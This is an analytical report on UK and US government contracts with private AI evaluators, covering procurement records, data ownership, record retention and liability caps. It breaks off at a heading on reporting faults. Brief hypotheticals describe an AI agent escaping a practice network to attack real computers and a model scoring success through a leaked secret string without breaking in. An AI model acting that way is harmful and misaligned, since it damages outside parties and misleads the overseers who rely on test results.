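# Confidentiality and auditability in government contracts with private AI evaluators

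## The parties, the agreements between them and the evidence a test leaves

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do, or how well its safeguards hold when someone tries to bypass them. Since 2023, governments have paid private firms and non-profits to build and run these tests, mostly to learn whether new models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical and biological weapons. Confidentiality and auditability conflict in these contracts. Everyone involved has a reason to keep the material behind a result confidential, because it includes working attacks, companies' secrets and test questions that lose their value once a model has trained on them. But an outsider needs much of the same material to check the result.

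The developer is the company that made the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The buyer is the government department, institute or regulator that pays for a test of the model, and the evaluator is the firm or non-profit that the buyer pays to build or run the test. An outside auditor is anyone else who examines the evaluator's work, such as a national audit office, a court or a second testing team. Here "audit" means that examination, though writers on AI policy often use the word differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses it to mean the independent verification of a developer's safety and security claims, with access to non-public information.

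### Why governments buy evaluations

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has the fullest public record of any buyer. It is the parent of the AI Security Institute (AISI, until 2025 the AI Safety Institute), which exists to minimise the surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid advances in AI, according to DSIT's contract award notice *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025). AISI does not approve or ban models, as Eastern Eye noted in *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. The European Commission, which is a regulator, has also put evaluation work out to tender.

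AISI needs outside evaluations because its budget can fund more work than its staff can do. It has roughly 100 employees and £360 million of government money, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, which makes it one of the largest bodies of its kind. When DSIT (2025) hired a company called Smarter Society to administer a fund for outside evaluations, it explained that AISI needed them "to massively increase the number of evaluations in our suite".

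Some of the work also needs large numbers of people. A human uplift study compares how well people do a dangerous or difficult task with and without a model's help. DSIT (2025) asked the recruitment platform Prolific for participants for about 20 such studies, with an average of 200 people each, or about 4,000 in total. According to Stotles' *AISI ChemBio*, a copy of a tender notice, AISI wanted suppliers to write chemistry and biology questions and grading rubrics, and to provide experts to grade answers and take the tests as a human baseline.

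Scarce expertise is another reason, which DSIT stated more formally than the others but explained least. In *Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities on National Security* (2023), DSIT justified hiring the security firm Trail of Bits without competition by claiming that only this firm could supply the services, "owing to technical reasons". It used the same wording for the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific in *Analysis and Research to support the UK AISI’s AI Safety Programmes* (2024). The wording follows a legal exemption from competition, so it is weak evidence that nobody else could have done the work. By July 2025, a cyber and autonomy contract drew 18 tenders. The market may have grown, or DSIT may have overstated the scarcity earlier.

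### The agreements behind one test

Up to three agreements may apply to a single test. The developer and the government agree on access to the model, the government and the evaluator agree on the work, and the evaluator may also have a contract with the developer.

In Britain the agreements on access are voluntary, so access can stop. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported that AISI has such agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others; the US government also has testing agreements with developers. In October 2026 a British minister confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* also cited reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers pending a US review.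 In September AISI had written that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the US had access to the Mythos 5.1 model.

The contract between government and evaluator is the most visible of the three, because UK procurement rules require some publication. The fullest text available is DSIT's *Short Form Contract for the Supply of Goods and/or Services* with Gray Swan, an American AI security firm, for work on safeguards and offensive cyber capability. DSIT blacked out the specification, the charges and the dates. A notice with the same title (DSIT, 2024) gives a price of £128,770 and a period of 29 January to 25 March 2024, which are almost certainly the missing details. DSIT has released at least one other contract in redacted form. It attached documents to the notice of a second Gray Swan contract (DSIT, 2024), and BidStats' *AI Specific Attacks and Safeguards* shows a redacted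 file for the firm Pattern Labs.

There is little public evidence of direct contracts between evaluators and developers. Gray Swan describes itself on its *Latest News* page as "bulletproofing AI models for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic". Pattern Labs said on its website that it enables labs to push the frontier of technology, according to PublicTechnology's report on the firm's work for AISI. Neither firm appears to have published a contract with a developer. Brundage and colleagues write that when developers grant deep access, they generally do so through bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessment.

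If a developer gives AISI access on condition of secrecy, AISI may have to write the same condition into its contract with the evaluator, a practice known as flow-down. The evaluator is then bound by a term from an agreement it did not sign. An evaluator that also works for the developer may owe it confidentiality under a separate contract between them. How far either happens in the British cases is unknown. Not every test needs all three agreements. The Pattern Labs work covered the OpenAI system behind ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama 2, and anyone who accepts Meta's licence can download Llama 2 and run it on a private machine.

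### One cyber test and its record

Under a 2025 contract, DSIT paid SpecOpsInc, a Seattle company, £999,600 for cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks without harming anybody (DSIT, 2025). The ranges had to resemble a company's network closely enough for an AI agent to attempt an attack from start to finish.

SpecOpsInc first had to specify the network in a form compatible with Inspect, AISI's platform for running evaluations, and then specify tasks within it. For each task, it had to give AISI a solver, which is a worked solution that proves the task is possible. It also had to write an automated grader that reports how far the model got, and estimate how much expertise a human would need for the same task. Nobody was allowed to try the task details on any model with logging. DSIT gave no reason, but the likely one is that if a model runs on its developer's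 servers and those servers keep logs, the developer has a copy of the task details.

DSIT did not ask for an agent, the software that lets a model issue commands, read the replies and carry on, so someone else, presumably AISI, had to supply it. The notice doesn't include a model name or any results, so this account of what happens after delivery is based on what any test of this kind involves. The tester starts the range, sets which machines the model can reach, connects a particular version of the model, lets it make a number of attempts, runs the grader and writes a report.

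Together these steps leave an evaluation record, meaning everything someone would need to check the result. Who first holds each part depends largely on whose machines run the test.

| Part of the record | First holder if AISI runs the test | First holder if the evaluator runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Test items: network design, tasks, solutions | Evaluator, then AISI on delivery | Evaluator |
| Grader and human baselines | Evaluator, then AISI on delivery | Evaluator |
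| Software and its versions, including the agent | AISI | Evaluator |
| Model settings the tester chooses, such as limits on time or attempts | AISI | Evaluator |
| Model settings behind the developer's interface, including the exact version | Developer | Developer |
| Network settings: what the model could reach | AISI | Evaluator |
| Transcripts of every command and reply | AISI, and the developer if its servers log | Evaluator, and the developer if its servers log |
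| Scores | AISI | Evaluator |
| Report | AISI | Evaluator, then AISI on delivery |

The SpecOpsInc purchase fits the middle column, since the firm built something for AISI's own platform. Gray Swan's first contract looks more like the right-hand column, because it required the supplier to work at its own premises and provide the equipment. Under that arrangement, the buyer may receive a report and scores while the transcripts and network settings stay on the evaluator's computers. The developer's row is the same in both columns. If the developer changes the model behind its interface from one week to the next, AISI and the evaluator may not be able to tell.

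### Spending, process and result

People who ask whether someone has audited an evaluation may have quite different checks in mind.

A spending audit asks whether public money was spent lawfully and well. The Gray Swan contract provides for this in its definition of "Audit", which covers an examination by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, of the "economy, efficiency and effectiveness" with which DSIT used its resources. The auditor needs the contract, the invoices and proof of delivery, and can do a good deal without reading any transcripts.

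A process audit checks whether the evaluator did what it said it did. In the SpecOpsInc case, an auditor would run the solvers to confirm that they work, compare the human baselines with the records of the people who did the tasks, and look for signs that staff had tried the tasks on a logging model. The auditor would need working files and software versions, and probably interviews.

A result audit checks whether another competent team would reach the same finding. A second team would take the range, connect the same version of the model with the same settings, and see whether it gets as far into the network. The two scores may differ by chance. If a model's true success rate on a task is 30%, ten attempts will produce between one and five successes in about 92% of cases, so a score of five does not contradict an earlier two. Repeating the test is also not enough, because the test itself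 may be flawed. Suppose the grader counts a task as solved when the model prints a secret string, and a copy of that string was left by mistake in a file the model can read from the start. The price may have been fair, the evaluator may have followed its specification exactly, and a second team that reused the grader would reproduce the score. Only a team that read the transcripts or wrote its own grader would find that the model had never broken into anything.

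Result audits are therefore the most demanding of the three. They also depend on the developer, because a second team cannot rerun a test on a model version that the company has withdrawn. None of the UK purchases described here was for repeating another team's test. The closest came in October 2025, when DSIT (2025), again without competition, paid SaferAI, a French organisation, £63,542.92 to review AISI's risk assessment methodologies. This was an outside review of method, commissioned by the department that houses AISI, and a sound method does not guarantee that a repeated test would give the same score.

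### What the UK has bought

British notices use two main award methods. In a direct award, DSIT picks one supplier without competition. In a call-off, it buys through a dynamic purchasing system, a standing list of approved suppliers. A call-off may not involve competition either, because the official register defines the label as "a mini-competition or direct purchase". Only the number of tenders shows whether suppliers competed, and many notices don't include it.

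DSIT's contracts with Pattern Labs show the change from direct awards to call-offs. The first was a direct award for cyber evaluation, safeguards analysis and advice. Its original price was £195,434 (DSIT, *Cyber, Safeguarding and Advisory Work*, 2024), and an amendment in April 2024 raised it to £293,151. The register's award field still shows the old figure, so totals based on that field omit £97,717. Two call-offs with identical dates followed in September 2024. DSIT paid £459,875 for work on attacks on AI safeguards and defences against them (DSIT, 2024), and £459,000 for the design of cyber evaluations (DSIT, 2024). The press rounded the first of these figures up to £500,000. The three contracts total about £1.2 million.

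The largest contract for evaluation research went to Rethink Priorities UK, a research organisation. The official notice confirms the supplier and the £5 million value, which is double DSIT's first estimate of £2.5 million. DSIT did not explain the increase. Quality counted for 70% of the assessment, price for 20% and social value for 10%. DSIT (2025) lists "Rethinks Priorities", at a San Francisco address, as the supplier of earlier capture-the-flag tests, in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden string. This is probably the same group with its name misspelt. DSIT also hired Faculty, a London AI company, to map the safeguards of closed-source systems (DSIT, 2024).

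| Supplier | Value | Contract dates | Award method | Notice published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits | £406,100 | 18 Sep–30 Oct 2023 | Direct | DSIT, Oct 2023 |
| Gryphon Scientific | £267,618, later £392,487 | 23 Jan (award)–8 Apr 2024 | Direct | DSIT, Jan 2024 |
| Gray Swan | £128,770 | 29 Jan–25 Mar 2024 | Direct | DSIT, Jan 2024 |
| Pattern Labs | £195,434, later £293,151 | 1 Feb–25 Apr 2024 | Direct | DSIT, Feb 2024 |
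| Gray Swan | £440,000 | 28 Jun–27 Oct 2024 | Call-off | DSIT, Aug 2024 |
| Pattern Labs (safeguards) | £459,875 | 17 Sep 2024–16 Jun 2025 | Call-off | DSIT, Oct 2024 |
| Pattern Labs (cyber) | £459,000 | 17 Sep 2024–16 Jun 2025 | Call-off | DSIT, Oct 2024 |
| Smarter Society | £2,300,000 | 21 Oct 2024–31 Mar 2025 | Call-off | DSIT, Oct 2025 |
| Faculty | £298,630 | 11 Nov 2024–31 Mar 2025 | Call-off | DSIT, Nov 2024 |
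| "Rethinks Priorities" | £545,000 | 3 Dec 2024–30 Sep 2025 | Call-off | DSIT, Oct 2025 |
| SpecOpsInc | £999,600 | 13 Mar–30 Apr 2025 | Call-off | DSIT, Jun 2025 |
| Rethink Priorities UK | £5,000,000 | From 1 Jul 2025, no end date given | Call-off, 18 tenders | DSIT, Jul 2025 |
| Prolific | £5,000,000 | From 21 Aug 2025, no end date given | Call-off, 2 tenders | DSIT, Sep 2025 |

The list is a selection from the public registers and may well miss purchases with uninformative titles. DSIT published the Prolific award under the title "5000000", and *AISI RU Strategy Services* (DSIT, 2025) describes a £4.9 million contract with a firm called Amber Labs only as "Research Unit Strategy Services", so it is unclear whether any of the work concerned testing. The notices for SpecOpsInc, Smarter Society and the capture-the-flag contract all appeared after the work had ended, six months after in Smarter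 Society's case, so an outsider relying on the registers could not have asked about the tests while the evaluators were still building them.

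## Who owns and keeps the evaluation data

Most of DSIT's 46-page contract with Gray Swan, for "Robust Safeguards and Offensive Cyber Capability Measurement", is version 1.4 of the government's Short Form Contract, a standard form for buying goods and services. The parts specific to Gray Swan are an order form and two annexes, the specification (Annex 2) and the charges (Annex 3), which DSIT withheld under the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for commercial interests. The only special term DSIT added to the order form concerns modern slavery. The standard terms can still be read, and they cover much of who owns the evaluation record, who holds it and how long it must be kept, but some of the answers depend on the withheld specification.

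### What counts as Government Data

The contract defines "Government Data" as data, text, drawings, diagrams, images and sounds, in any medium, that DSIT supplies to Gray Swan or that Gray Swan "is required to generate, process, store or transmit pursuant to the Contract". The term also covers personal data for which DSIT is legally responsible.

Any report that Gray Swan had to write is Government Data. The status of the transcripts is less certain and depends on the specification. If it required Gray Swan to record every command and reply, the transcripts are Government Data too. If it required only a report on how well the safeguards held, Gray Swan could argue that the transcripts were its own working papers. DSIT could reasonably reply that clause 6.2 requires the supplier to keep "full and accurate records and accounts on everything to do with the Contract", that this includes transcripts,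 and that any text the supplier must store under the contract is Government Data. Gray Swan might respond that clause 6.2 is about invoices and timesheets. DSIT's reading seems better because "everything" is hard to limit to invoices, but a clear specification would have avoided the argument.

The list doesn't include software. DSIT could argue that source code is covered because it is a kind of text. But the contract elsewhere defines deliverables as "Goods, Services, and/or software", which suggests that the drafters named software when they meant to include it.

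### Ownership and the two licences

Government Data does not always belong to the government. One clause makes an exception for Government Data "owned or licenced by the Supplier", so some of it may belong to Gray Swan, the supplier. Ownership depends mainly on clause 9, which covers intellectual property.

Each side keeps the intellectual property it developed independently of the contract, before or during the work. DSIT owns the rights in any materials that Gray Swan created under the contract. If Gray Swan wrote new attack prompts for DSIT and ran them through testing software it had built a year earlier, DSIT would own the rights in the prompts and Gray Swan would keep the software.

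The contract lets each side use the other's property, since neither could do much with its own alone. Gray Swan gives DSIT a permanent, free licence to use, copy and adapt its earlier property, as far as DSIT needs this to use what it bought. DSIT may pass this licence on, for example to a second testing team. DSIT lets Gray Swan use the new material for the contracted work and for "commercially exploiting" that material. Gray Swan could therefore sell other customers, including developers, a test that the British public paid for, as far as the confidentiality clauses allow.

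The two sides must also keep a running record of any new intellectual property, unless they agree otherwise in writing. The record would show who owns which parts of a test, but neither side appears to have published one. Ownership gets harder to trace when the government hires the same contractor again. DSIT's notice for the second Gray Swan contract describes cyber tests made "by building on our existing work". The resulting software could contain tools that Gray Swan already owned, material that DSIT owns from the first contract, and later additions.

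### Owning the files and having them

A department can own the rights in a transcript without having a copy of it. Gray Swan did the work at its own premises, which were probably in the United States, because DSIT's award notice gives an address in Pittsburgh and the contract's annex on personal data names the US as the place of processing. Unless Gray Swan sent the transcripts to London during the work, DSIT may have owned files that existed only on a company's computers abroad. The order form required weekly meetings and weekly progress reports, so DSIT had regular chances to ask for samples, but it is not known whether it did.

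Clause 13 requires Gray Swan to back up all Government Data, store the backups at an agreed off-site location and send DSIT copies on reasonable request. The stricter Clause 13.7.1 requires the company to provide all Government Data, in an agreed format, within 10 working days of a written request. If data is lost or corrupted, Gray Swan must tell DSIT immediately, and DSIT can require it to restore the data within five working days. Gray Swan must also have documented processes for making the data available promptly if it stops trading, which is sensible because the company is young.

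All these duties continue after the contract ends, but the handover duty applies only if DSIT asks. The standard terms don't require the supplier to send the full record when the work finishes, so a buyer satisfied with the report may never obtain the evidence behind it.

### Keeping records and deleting them

Clause 6.2 requires Gray Swan to keep its records for seven years after the contract ends. The contract was due to end on 25 March 2024, so the records should exist until March 2031, although two other clauses could lead to their removal much earlier.

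Clause 10.5.1.4 requires the supplier to "promptly delete or return" Government Data when the contract ends early for certain reasons, including a serious breach by the supplier, its insolvency, an unresolved conflict of interest, or a decision by DSIT to end the contract without giving a reason. The clause doesn't apply if the contract runs to its planned end, and no public evidence suggests that this one ended early.

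After an early termination, however, Gray Swan would have to keep a transcript for seven years and also promptly delete or return it. The clause makes an exception for copies that the supplier must keep "by Law", but the contract defines law as legislation, court judgments, regulators' rules and the like, which doesn't include a duty under the contract itself. A careful supplier would send everything to DSIT and ask in writing what to keep, but another might simply delete the files, because the clause doesn't specify who chooses between deletion and return. (For personal data, a separate clause gives that choice to the party legally responsible for the data.) DSIT could object that the firm had destroyed records it was bound to keep, but the transcripts would be gone. This is a serious flaw because an outside auditor would have the most reason to read the transcripts when DSIT had ended a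 contract over a breach or a conflict of interest.

Clause 13.7.4 also lets DSIT, as the buyer, require the supplier to securely erase all Government Data, including any copies, unless the law requires the supplier to keep them. This power has a good security purpose, because a department may not want working attacks to remain on a private company's computers. But DSIT does not have to take a copy first, so it could order the destruction of the only complete record of a test it paid for.

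This clause contains the exception for data "owned or licenced by the Supplier", which makes the power less certain. DSIT licenses the new material back to Gray Swan, so the firm could argue that the exception lets it keep the attacks it wrote for DSIT. The wording might instead refer only to data that Gray Swan licenses to others. A buyer worried about dangerous material should not want to rely on either reading.

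### What Gray Swan had to deliver

Without Annex 2, the public cannot tell whether Gray Swan had to hand over transcripts and settings or only finished reports and tools. On this point, the order form states only that the contract was for services, not goods.

Descriptions of other purchases give some idea of what DSIT usually asks for. Under the second Gray Swan contract, it bought capture-the-flag scenarios that were to be kept private, an exercise simulating a whole attack, and scenarios for measuring how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards of AI agents. DSIT's cyber contract with Pattern Labs was for a plan for a set of evaluations, the questions themselves, and advice on how to use them. BidStats' copy of the notice for the firm's safeguards contract lists reports, code for new attacks and defences, and computational experiments. DSIT's *Cyber Evaluations*, a £590,500 award to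 the cybersecurity company Hack The Box, was for a set of cyber ranges resembling critical national infrastructure.

None of these descriptions mentions transcripts, but this is weak evidence because each is only a few lines long and the full specifications may well be more demanding. The omission matters less for the Hack The Box ranges, which had to work with Inspect, so AISI could run the tests and keep the transcripts itself. The risk is greater when the evaluator runs the experiments, as Pattern Labs might have done for its safeguards work and Gray Swan probably did in early 2024.

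Gray Swan's terms may not apply to other contractors. The AI Safety Institute's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2024), for Faculty's survey of AI safeguards, used different standard terms, written for an AI purchasing system, and put the specification in a separate schedule. DSIT's other call-offs, including the second Gray Swan contract, may also have different rules on ownership and retention.

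### A request after eight months

Suppose Gray Swan reported in March 2024 that a model's safeguards had blocked nearly every attack. In November, another team gets past the same safeguards in an afternoon, and DSIT begins to doubt the report. On 25 November, eight months after the contract's end date, DSIT writes to Gray Swan asking for the transcripts.

DSIT's best argument is clause 13.7.1, which requires Gray Swan to provide the transcripts by 9 December if they are Government Data. If the firm disputes that they are, DSIT can point to the seven-year duty to keep records, and it has separate audit rights that could get an auditor into the firm's premises. Once the transcripts arrive, DSIT can give copies to the second team without asking permission, because under clause 9 it owns the rights in material created under the contract.

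None of this works if Gray Swan never saved the transcripts, or if DSIT told it in April to erase everything. If the firm has the files but refuses to send them, DSIT can't threaten to end the contract, because it is already over. DSIT would have to ask for a meeting of senior staff, which must take place within 28 days, and then try mediation, arbitration or the courts.

If Gray Swan owned the test software before the contract, DSIT would have a permanent licence to use it, but would have a copy only if the specification had made the software a deliverable. The duty to hand over data probably does not extend to software. Without a copy, DSIT could still read the transcripts and might find, for instance, that the grader had counted harmful answers as refusals. It could then write a new grader and rescore the old answers, but it could not repeat the original test with the same software. By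 November, the developer might also have replaced the model.

| Part of the record | Who owns it | Can DSIT get it in November? |
|---|---|---|
| Final report | DSIT | It should already have it |
| Transcripts and settings files | DSIT, if Gray Swan created them under the contract | Yes, if they count as Government Data and still exist |
| Grader written for this contract | DSIT | Only clearly so if the specification required delivery |
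| Gray Swan's earlier test software | Gray Swan | DSIT may use it, but has no clear right to a copy |
| The exact model version tested | Developer | Not under this contract, which the developer did not sign |

### US data-rights clauses

US civilian agencies have traditionally used the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main body of purchasing rules. Its general data clause, 52.227-14, defines data as recorded information in any form, including software, and excludes only information incidental to running the contract, such as financial records. A transcript would clearly qualify. The government gets "unlimited rights" in data that the contractor first produces under the contract, so it may use, copy or publish the data for any purpose and let others do the same.

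These rights do not by themselves give the government the files. If the contract includes a companion clause, 52.227-16, the contracting officer (the agency official in charge of the contract) can order any data that the contractor first produced or specifically used in the work. The officer can do this until three years after the agency accepts the last deliverable, and the agency pays the contractor to prepare and send the data. In the November example, a US agency with this clause could order the transcripts without showing that the specification had required them. DSIT's right has no fixed end date and doesn't require it to pay for the copies, but it is less clear which files the right covers.

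The American rules create much the same difficulty as the British ones for the evaluator's earlier software. A contractor may normally withhold software that it developed at its own expense and keeps as a trade secret, and instead describe to the government what the software does. The agency can require delivery, with limits on how it uses the software, only if it includes the optional wording for this in the contract.

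Clause 52.227-17, on "special works", is for material that the government commissions mainly for its own use. It also gives the government unlimited rights, and bars the contractor from using or publishing the new material without written permission unless the contract provides otherwise. This clause better suits an agency buying secret test questions, while an evaluator that hoped to resell the questions would prefer the general clause or DSIT's terms.

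These are the clauses as they stood before a recent overhaul of the FAR. Agencies have been adopting the new text through class deviations, which let them use it before the formal rulemaking is complete. The Department of Commerce (2025), whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests AI models, adopted rewritten versions of Parts 1 to 53, effective 15 January 2026. Clause numbers and wording may differ in newer contracts, so an auditor would need to read the contract itself. No US agency appears to have published a contract with an AI evaluator in as much detail as DSIT did, so it is unknown which data clause any particular American evaluator has accepted.

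### The General Services Administration's AI clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys for itself and runs contracts that other agencies can buy through. On 28 September 2026 it issued clause 552.239-7001, "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems". The clause, which took effect on 19 October according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, makes the government the owner of its data and forbids contractors to train models on that data without express permission.

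The GSA clause would rarely apply to an evaluator. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), it applies only when the government is buying a system in which a language model is a "material feature" and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. An evaluator mostly sells tests and findings. It may well use a language model to write attacks or grade answers, but the clause excludes models that a contractor uses only in its own operations. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) likewise describes the clause as concerning the delivery of AI models, not the use of AI.

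The clause does apply if an evaluator sells the agency a tool built on a language model, such as an automated attacker that government staff operate themselves. The contracting officer can also extend the clause to cases it would normally exclude. In either case, the purchase must go through GSA for the clause to apply. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), a January 2026 memo that set out the framework for these changes, applied them to GSA's own contracting activities and procurements. If the Department of Commerce hires an evaluator under its own contract, the clause does not apply automatically.

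The clause might also cover an evaluator that is a subcontractor of the company selling the model. The seller must pass the requirements on to subcontractors that handle government data while designing, developing, deploying, or operating and monitoring an AI system. The clause takes these four categories from a risk framework by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. That framework has a separate category for testing and evaluation, which the clause omits. But the framework also lists evaluators among the people who operate and monitor systems, so a testing firm could not be sure it was exempt.

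Where the clause did apply, it would protect only part of the evaluation record. Prompts and answers would probably count as government data, but according to Mondaq, the final text's definition of outputs omits metadata and logs. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the March draft, had included both. Logs are often the only record of times, software versions and error messages, which a second team may need to repeat a test. The clause also leaves contractors the scripts, configurations and workflows they developed for use across several customers.

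The clause is also stricter about deletion than the Gray Swan contract. When the contract closes, the contractor must permanently delete government data, including backups, and document the deletion, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise in writing. Legal 500 advises contractors to settle any conflict with record-keeping duties in advance. For an evaluator, that would mean getting a written instruction to keep its transcripts, or handing over a full copy, before deletion begins.

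The clause may be more useful when the government tests a model it has bought. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that the government reserves the right to run automated assessments of the model for safety and truthfulness. The seller must give 30 days' notice before adding or replacing a model, and a system that works through several steps must provide a summary of the steps it records. With that information, a tester could tell which model it had tested and whether the model had changed since. DSIT could not have learned this from its contract with Gray Swan.

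## Who pays when an evaluation is wrong or causes damage

An evaluation can miss a dangerous capability or report one that the model doesn't have. It can also harm people outside the test, for example if an AI agent gets out of a practice network and attacks real computers. DSIT's contract with Gray Swan caps the firm's liability to the department at 125% of the price, which could be far less than the harm done. An injured outsider could sue for more, but would have to win without help from the contract.

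### When a wrong result breaks the contract

Gray Swan does not owe DSIT money just because a result is wrong. Clause 3.1.1.2 requires the firm to use "reasonable skill and care", and clause 3.1.1.3 adds "Good Industry Practice", meaning the care and foresight of a skilled and experienced firm in the same business. A careful test can still miss something. If a model succeeds in 5% of its attempts at an attack, ten attempts will all fail about 60% of the time. DSIT would have to show that a competent evaluator would have made more attempts or used better prompts, which may be difficult in a field with few settled standards.

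Clause 3.3.8 is stricter. The services, and anything the supplier uses to deliver them, must be of good quality and free from defects, however careful the supplier was. This would probably cover graders, test software and practice networks. If a grader counted harmful answers as refusals, DSIT could rely on that defect without proving carelessness. Gray Swan could still argue that a test was sound but too easy on the model, and only the withheld specification would show how demanding the test had to be.

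The contract also includes a warranty of at least 90 days against "all obvious defects". This would rarely help when an evaluation misses a capability, because a weak test of an unsafe model can produce the same report as a good test of a safe one.

### The cap and its exceptions

Clause 11.1 limits each side's total liability to 125% of the charges. All claims count towards the same total, whether DSIT sues for breach of contract or negligence. DSIT withheld the charges in Annex 3, so readers can't calculate the cap from the contract alone. If the charges matched the £128,770 in DSIT's award notice, the cap was about £160,963.

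The percentage is the government's default. Under the guidance to the Cabinet Office's *Short Form Contract* (2023), departments may raise it but should not lower it. DSIT kept the default. The guidance also advises against using this form for complex contracts or critical services, so its drafters probably weren't thinking of tests of offensive cyber capability when they chose the figure.

Under clause 11.2, neither side is liable to the other for "indirect losses", which the contract doesn't define, or for lost profits, savings, business opportunities or goodwill. If AISI had to publicly withdraw a finding, DSIT probably couldn't claim for the damage to its reputation, but it could end the contract with a supplier that had embarrassed it.

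Other liabilities have no limit, including bribery, fraud, death or injury caused by negligence, and anything else that the law doesn't allow a party to limit. Gray Swan also gives DSIT unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses, for claims by the firm's staff, unpaid taxes, and claims that its work infringes someone's intellectual property. An evaluator that copied a publisher's chemistry questions could therefore owe DSIT more than one that missed a chemical weapons risk through careless testing.

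Clause 8.3.1 contains an indemnity for the supplier's wilful misconduct, but the list of unlimited indemnities omits it. If a supplier's employee deliberately let an agent attack a real network, the 125% cap would apply to DSIT's claim unless an exception such as fraud applied. It is strange for a testing contract to cap liability for deliberate misconduct but not for taxes, though this may make more sense in a general purchasing form.

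A separate cap of £1 million, which the order form calls the "Data Protection Liability Cap", limits the indemnity in clause 13.7.5. That indemnity covers losses from a breach of data protection law or of any part of clause 13. Since clause 13 protects Government Data in general, the cap probably also applies if Gray Swan leaks or loses transcripts. That is likely to be its main use, because the only personal data the contract lists are the names, positions and contact details of staff.

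The order form gives the wrong clause numbers for this cap. It cites clauses 12.5 and 14.7(e), but clause 12 stops at 12.3, and clause 14.7 is about press announcements and has no paragraph (e). The matching clauses are 11.6 and 13.7.5, which the Cabinet Office's guidance numbers 12.6 and 14.7.5. The numbering probably differs because DSIT's version has two clauses numbered 1, which makes every later number one too low. The wrong references probably don't matter, because clause 11.6 refers to the cap by name and the definition of that name leads back to the right row of the order form.

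A mistake in clause 11.6 could matter more. The clause applies "Notwithstanding clause 11.1, but subject to clauses 11.1 and 11.3", so it both overrides the general cap and gives way to it. If the general cap prevails, DSIT could recover only about £161,000 for leaked transcripts, and the £1 million figure has no effect. If the two caps are separate, DSIT could recover up to £1 million. The second reading is more plausible because the Cabinet Office suggests a data cap of between £500,000 and £5 million. The general cap reaches £500,000 only if a contract is worth at least £400,000, which is a lot for a form meant for small purchases.

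### A £500,000 contract

Suppose DSIT buys a test for £500,000 on the Gray Swan terms. The general liability cap is 125% of the price, or £625,000. The price is close to what DSIT paid Pattern Labs for safeguards work and what it paid for capture-the-flag tests, though those contracts may have had different liability terms. The losses in the table are invented, and the table assumes the evaluator broke the contract and the outsider wins in court.

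| What goes wrong | Losses | What the evaluator owes DSIT | Who bears the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test misses a dangerous capability | DSIT: £600,000; victims of later attacks: £40 million | £600,000 | The victims |
| The test reports a capability that isn't there | DSIT: £150,000; developer: £20 million | £150,000 | The developer |
| An agent damages a delivery company, which sues the evaluator | Company: £3 million | Nothing | The evaluator, which owes the company £3 million |
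| An agent damages a delivery company, which sues DSIT | Company: £3 million, which DSIT must pay | £625,000 | DSIT, which is left with £2,375,000 |

When the test misses a capability, DSIT's own loss is the cost of a new test and an investigation. It could probably claim both, if it took reasonable steps to keep the costs down. The companies that criminals attacked with the model lost the £40 million, and DSIT's contract gives them no claim. They could try to sue the evaluator for negligence, but they would need to show that the bad report led to the attacks. This would be difficult because AISI doesn't approve models, and the developer might have released this one whatever the report said.

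After the false alarm, DSIT pays for staff time and a repeat of the test, and the developer loses sales because it delays a release. The developer didn't sign this contract either, but it may have its own contract with the evaluator, as customers of Gray Swan might. That contract could allow or rule out a claim for lost sales.

DSIT's costs depend heavily on whom the delivery company sues. If the company sues DSIT and wins, DSIT can pass on only £625,000 of the bill, and less if it has already claimed for the failed test itself.

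The cap can also hurt the evaluator. Suppose DSIT had wrongly told the evaluator that the delivery company's servers were part of the practice network. Clause 5 would relieve the evaluator of liability under the contract if it gave notice within 10 working days, showed that DSIT's mistake was the only cause and tried to limit the damage. But the delivery company could still sue the evaluator. If the evaluator had to pay £3 million, it could recover no more than £625,000 from DSIT.

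### Claims by outsiders

Someone harmed by another party's carelessness can sue for negligence without having a contract with that party. DSIT and the evaluator can agree to limit what they owe each other, but their agreement doesn't bind the delivery company, which never agreed to accept less than its full loss. Clause 11.1 mentions tort, the area of law that includes negligence, so DSIT can't avoid the cap by suing the evaluator for negligence instead of breach of contract.

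Clause 18.1 prevents outsiders from using the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act to enforce any of the contract's terms, so the delivery company couldn't sue the evaluator for breaking its promise to DSIT to provide a service free from defects. The clause preserves any rights outsiders have independently of that Act, which would include a claim in negligence. Similarly, the Cabinet Office says the data cap limits what the supplier owes the buyer but not what it may owe a third party.

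The delivery company would still have to prove its case, perhaps under another country's law if the damage happened there, and then collect the money. Clause 16 requires only "adequate" insurance. It doesn't specify an amount or type of cover, or require proof that a policy exists. If a young company with few assets lost a £3 million case, its insurance might determine how much the winner received.

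The contract could also affect what DSIT says about the accident. Under clause 12.2, the evaluator must cover DSIT's costs, up to the cap, from any breach of the law connected with the contract, which might include an agent's break-in. If the delivery company sued DSIT and this indemnity might apply, clause 26 would let the evaluator run the negotiations and the court case at its own expense. DSIT couldn't make admissions about the claim without the evaluator's written consent, which the evaluator couldn't unreasonably refuse. DSIT might therefore have to ask the evaluator before admitting that the test had caused the damage.

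### Duties to report a fault

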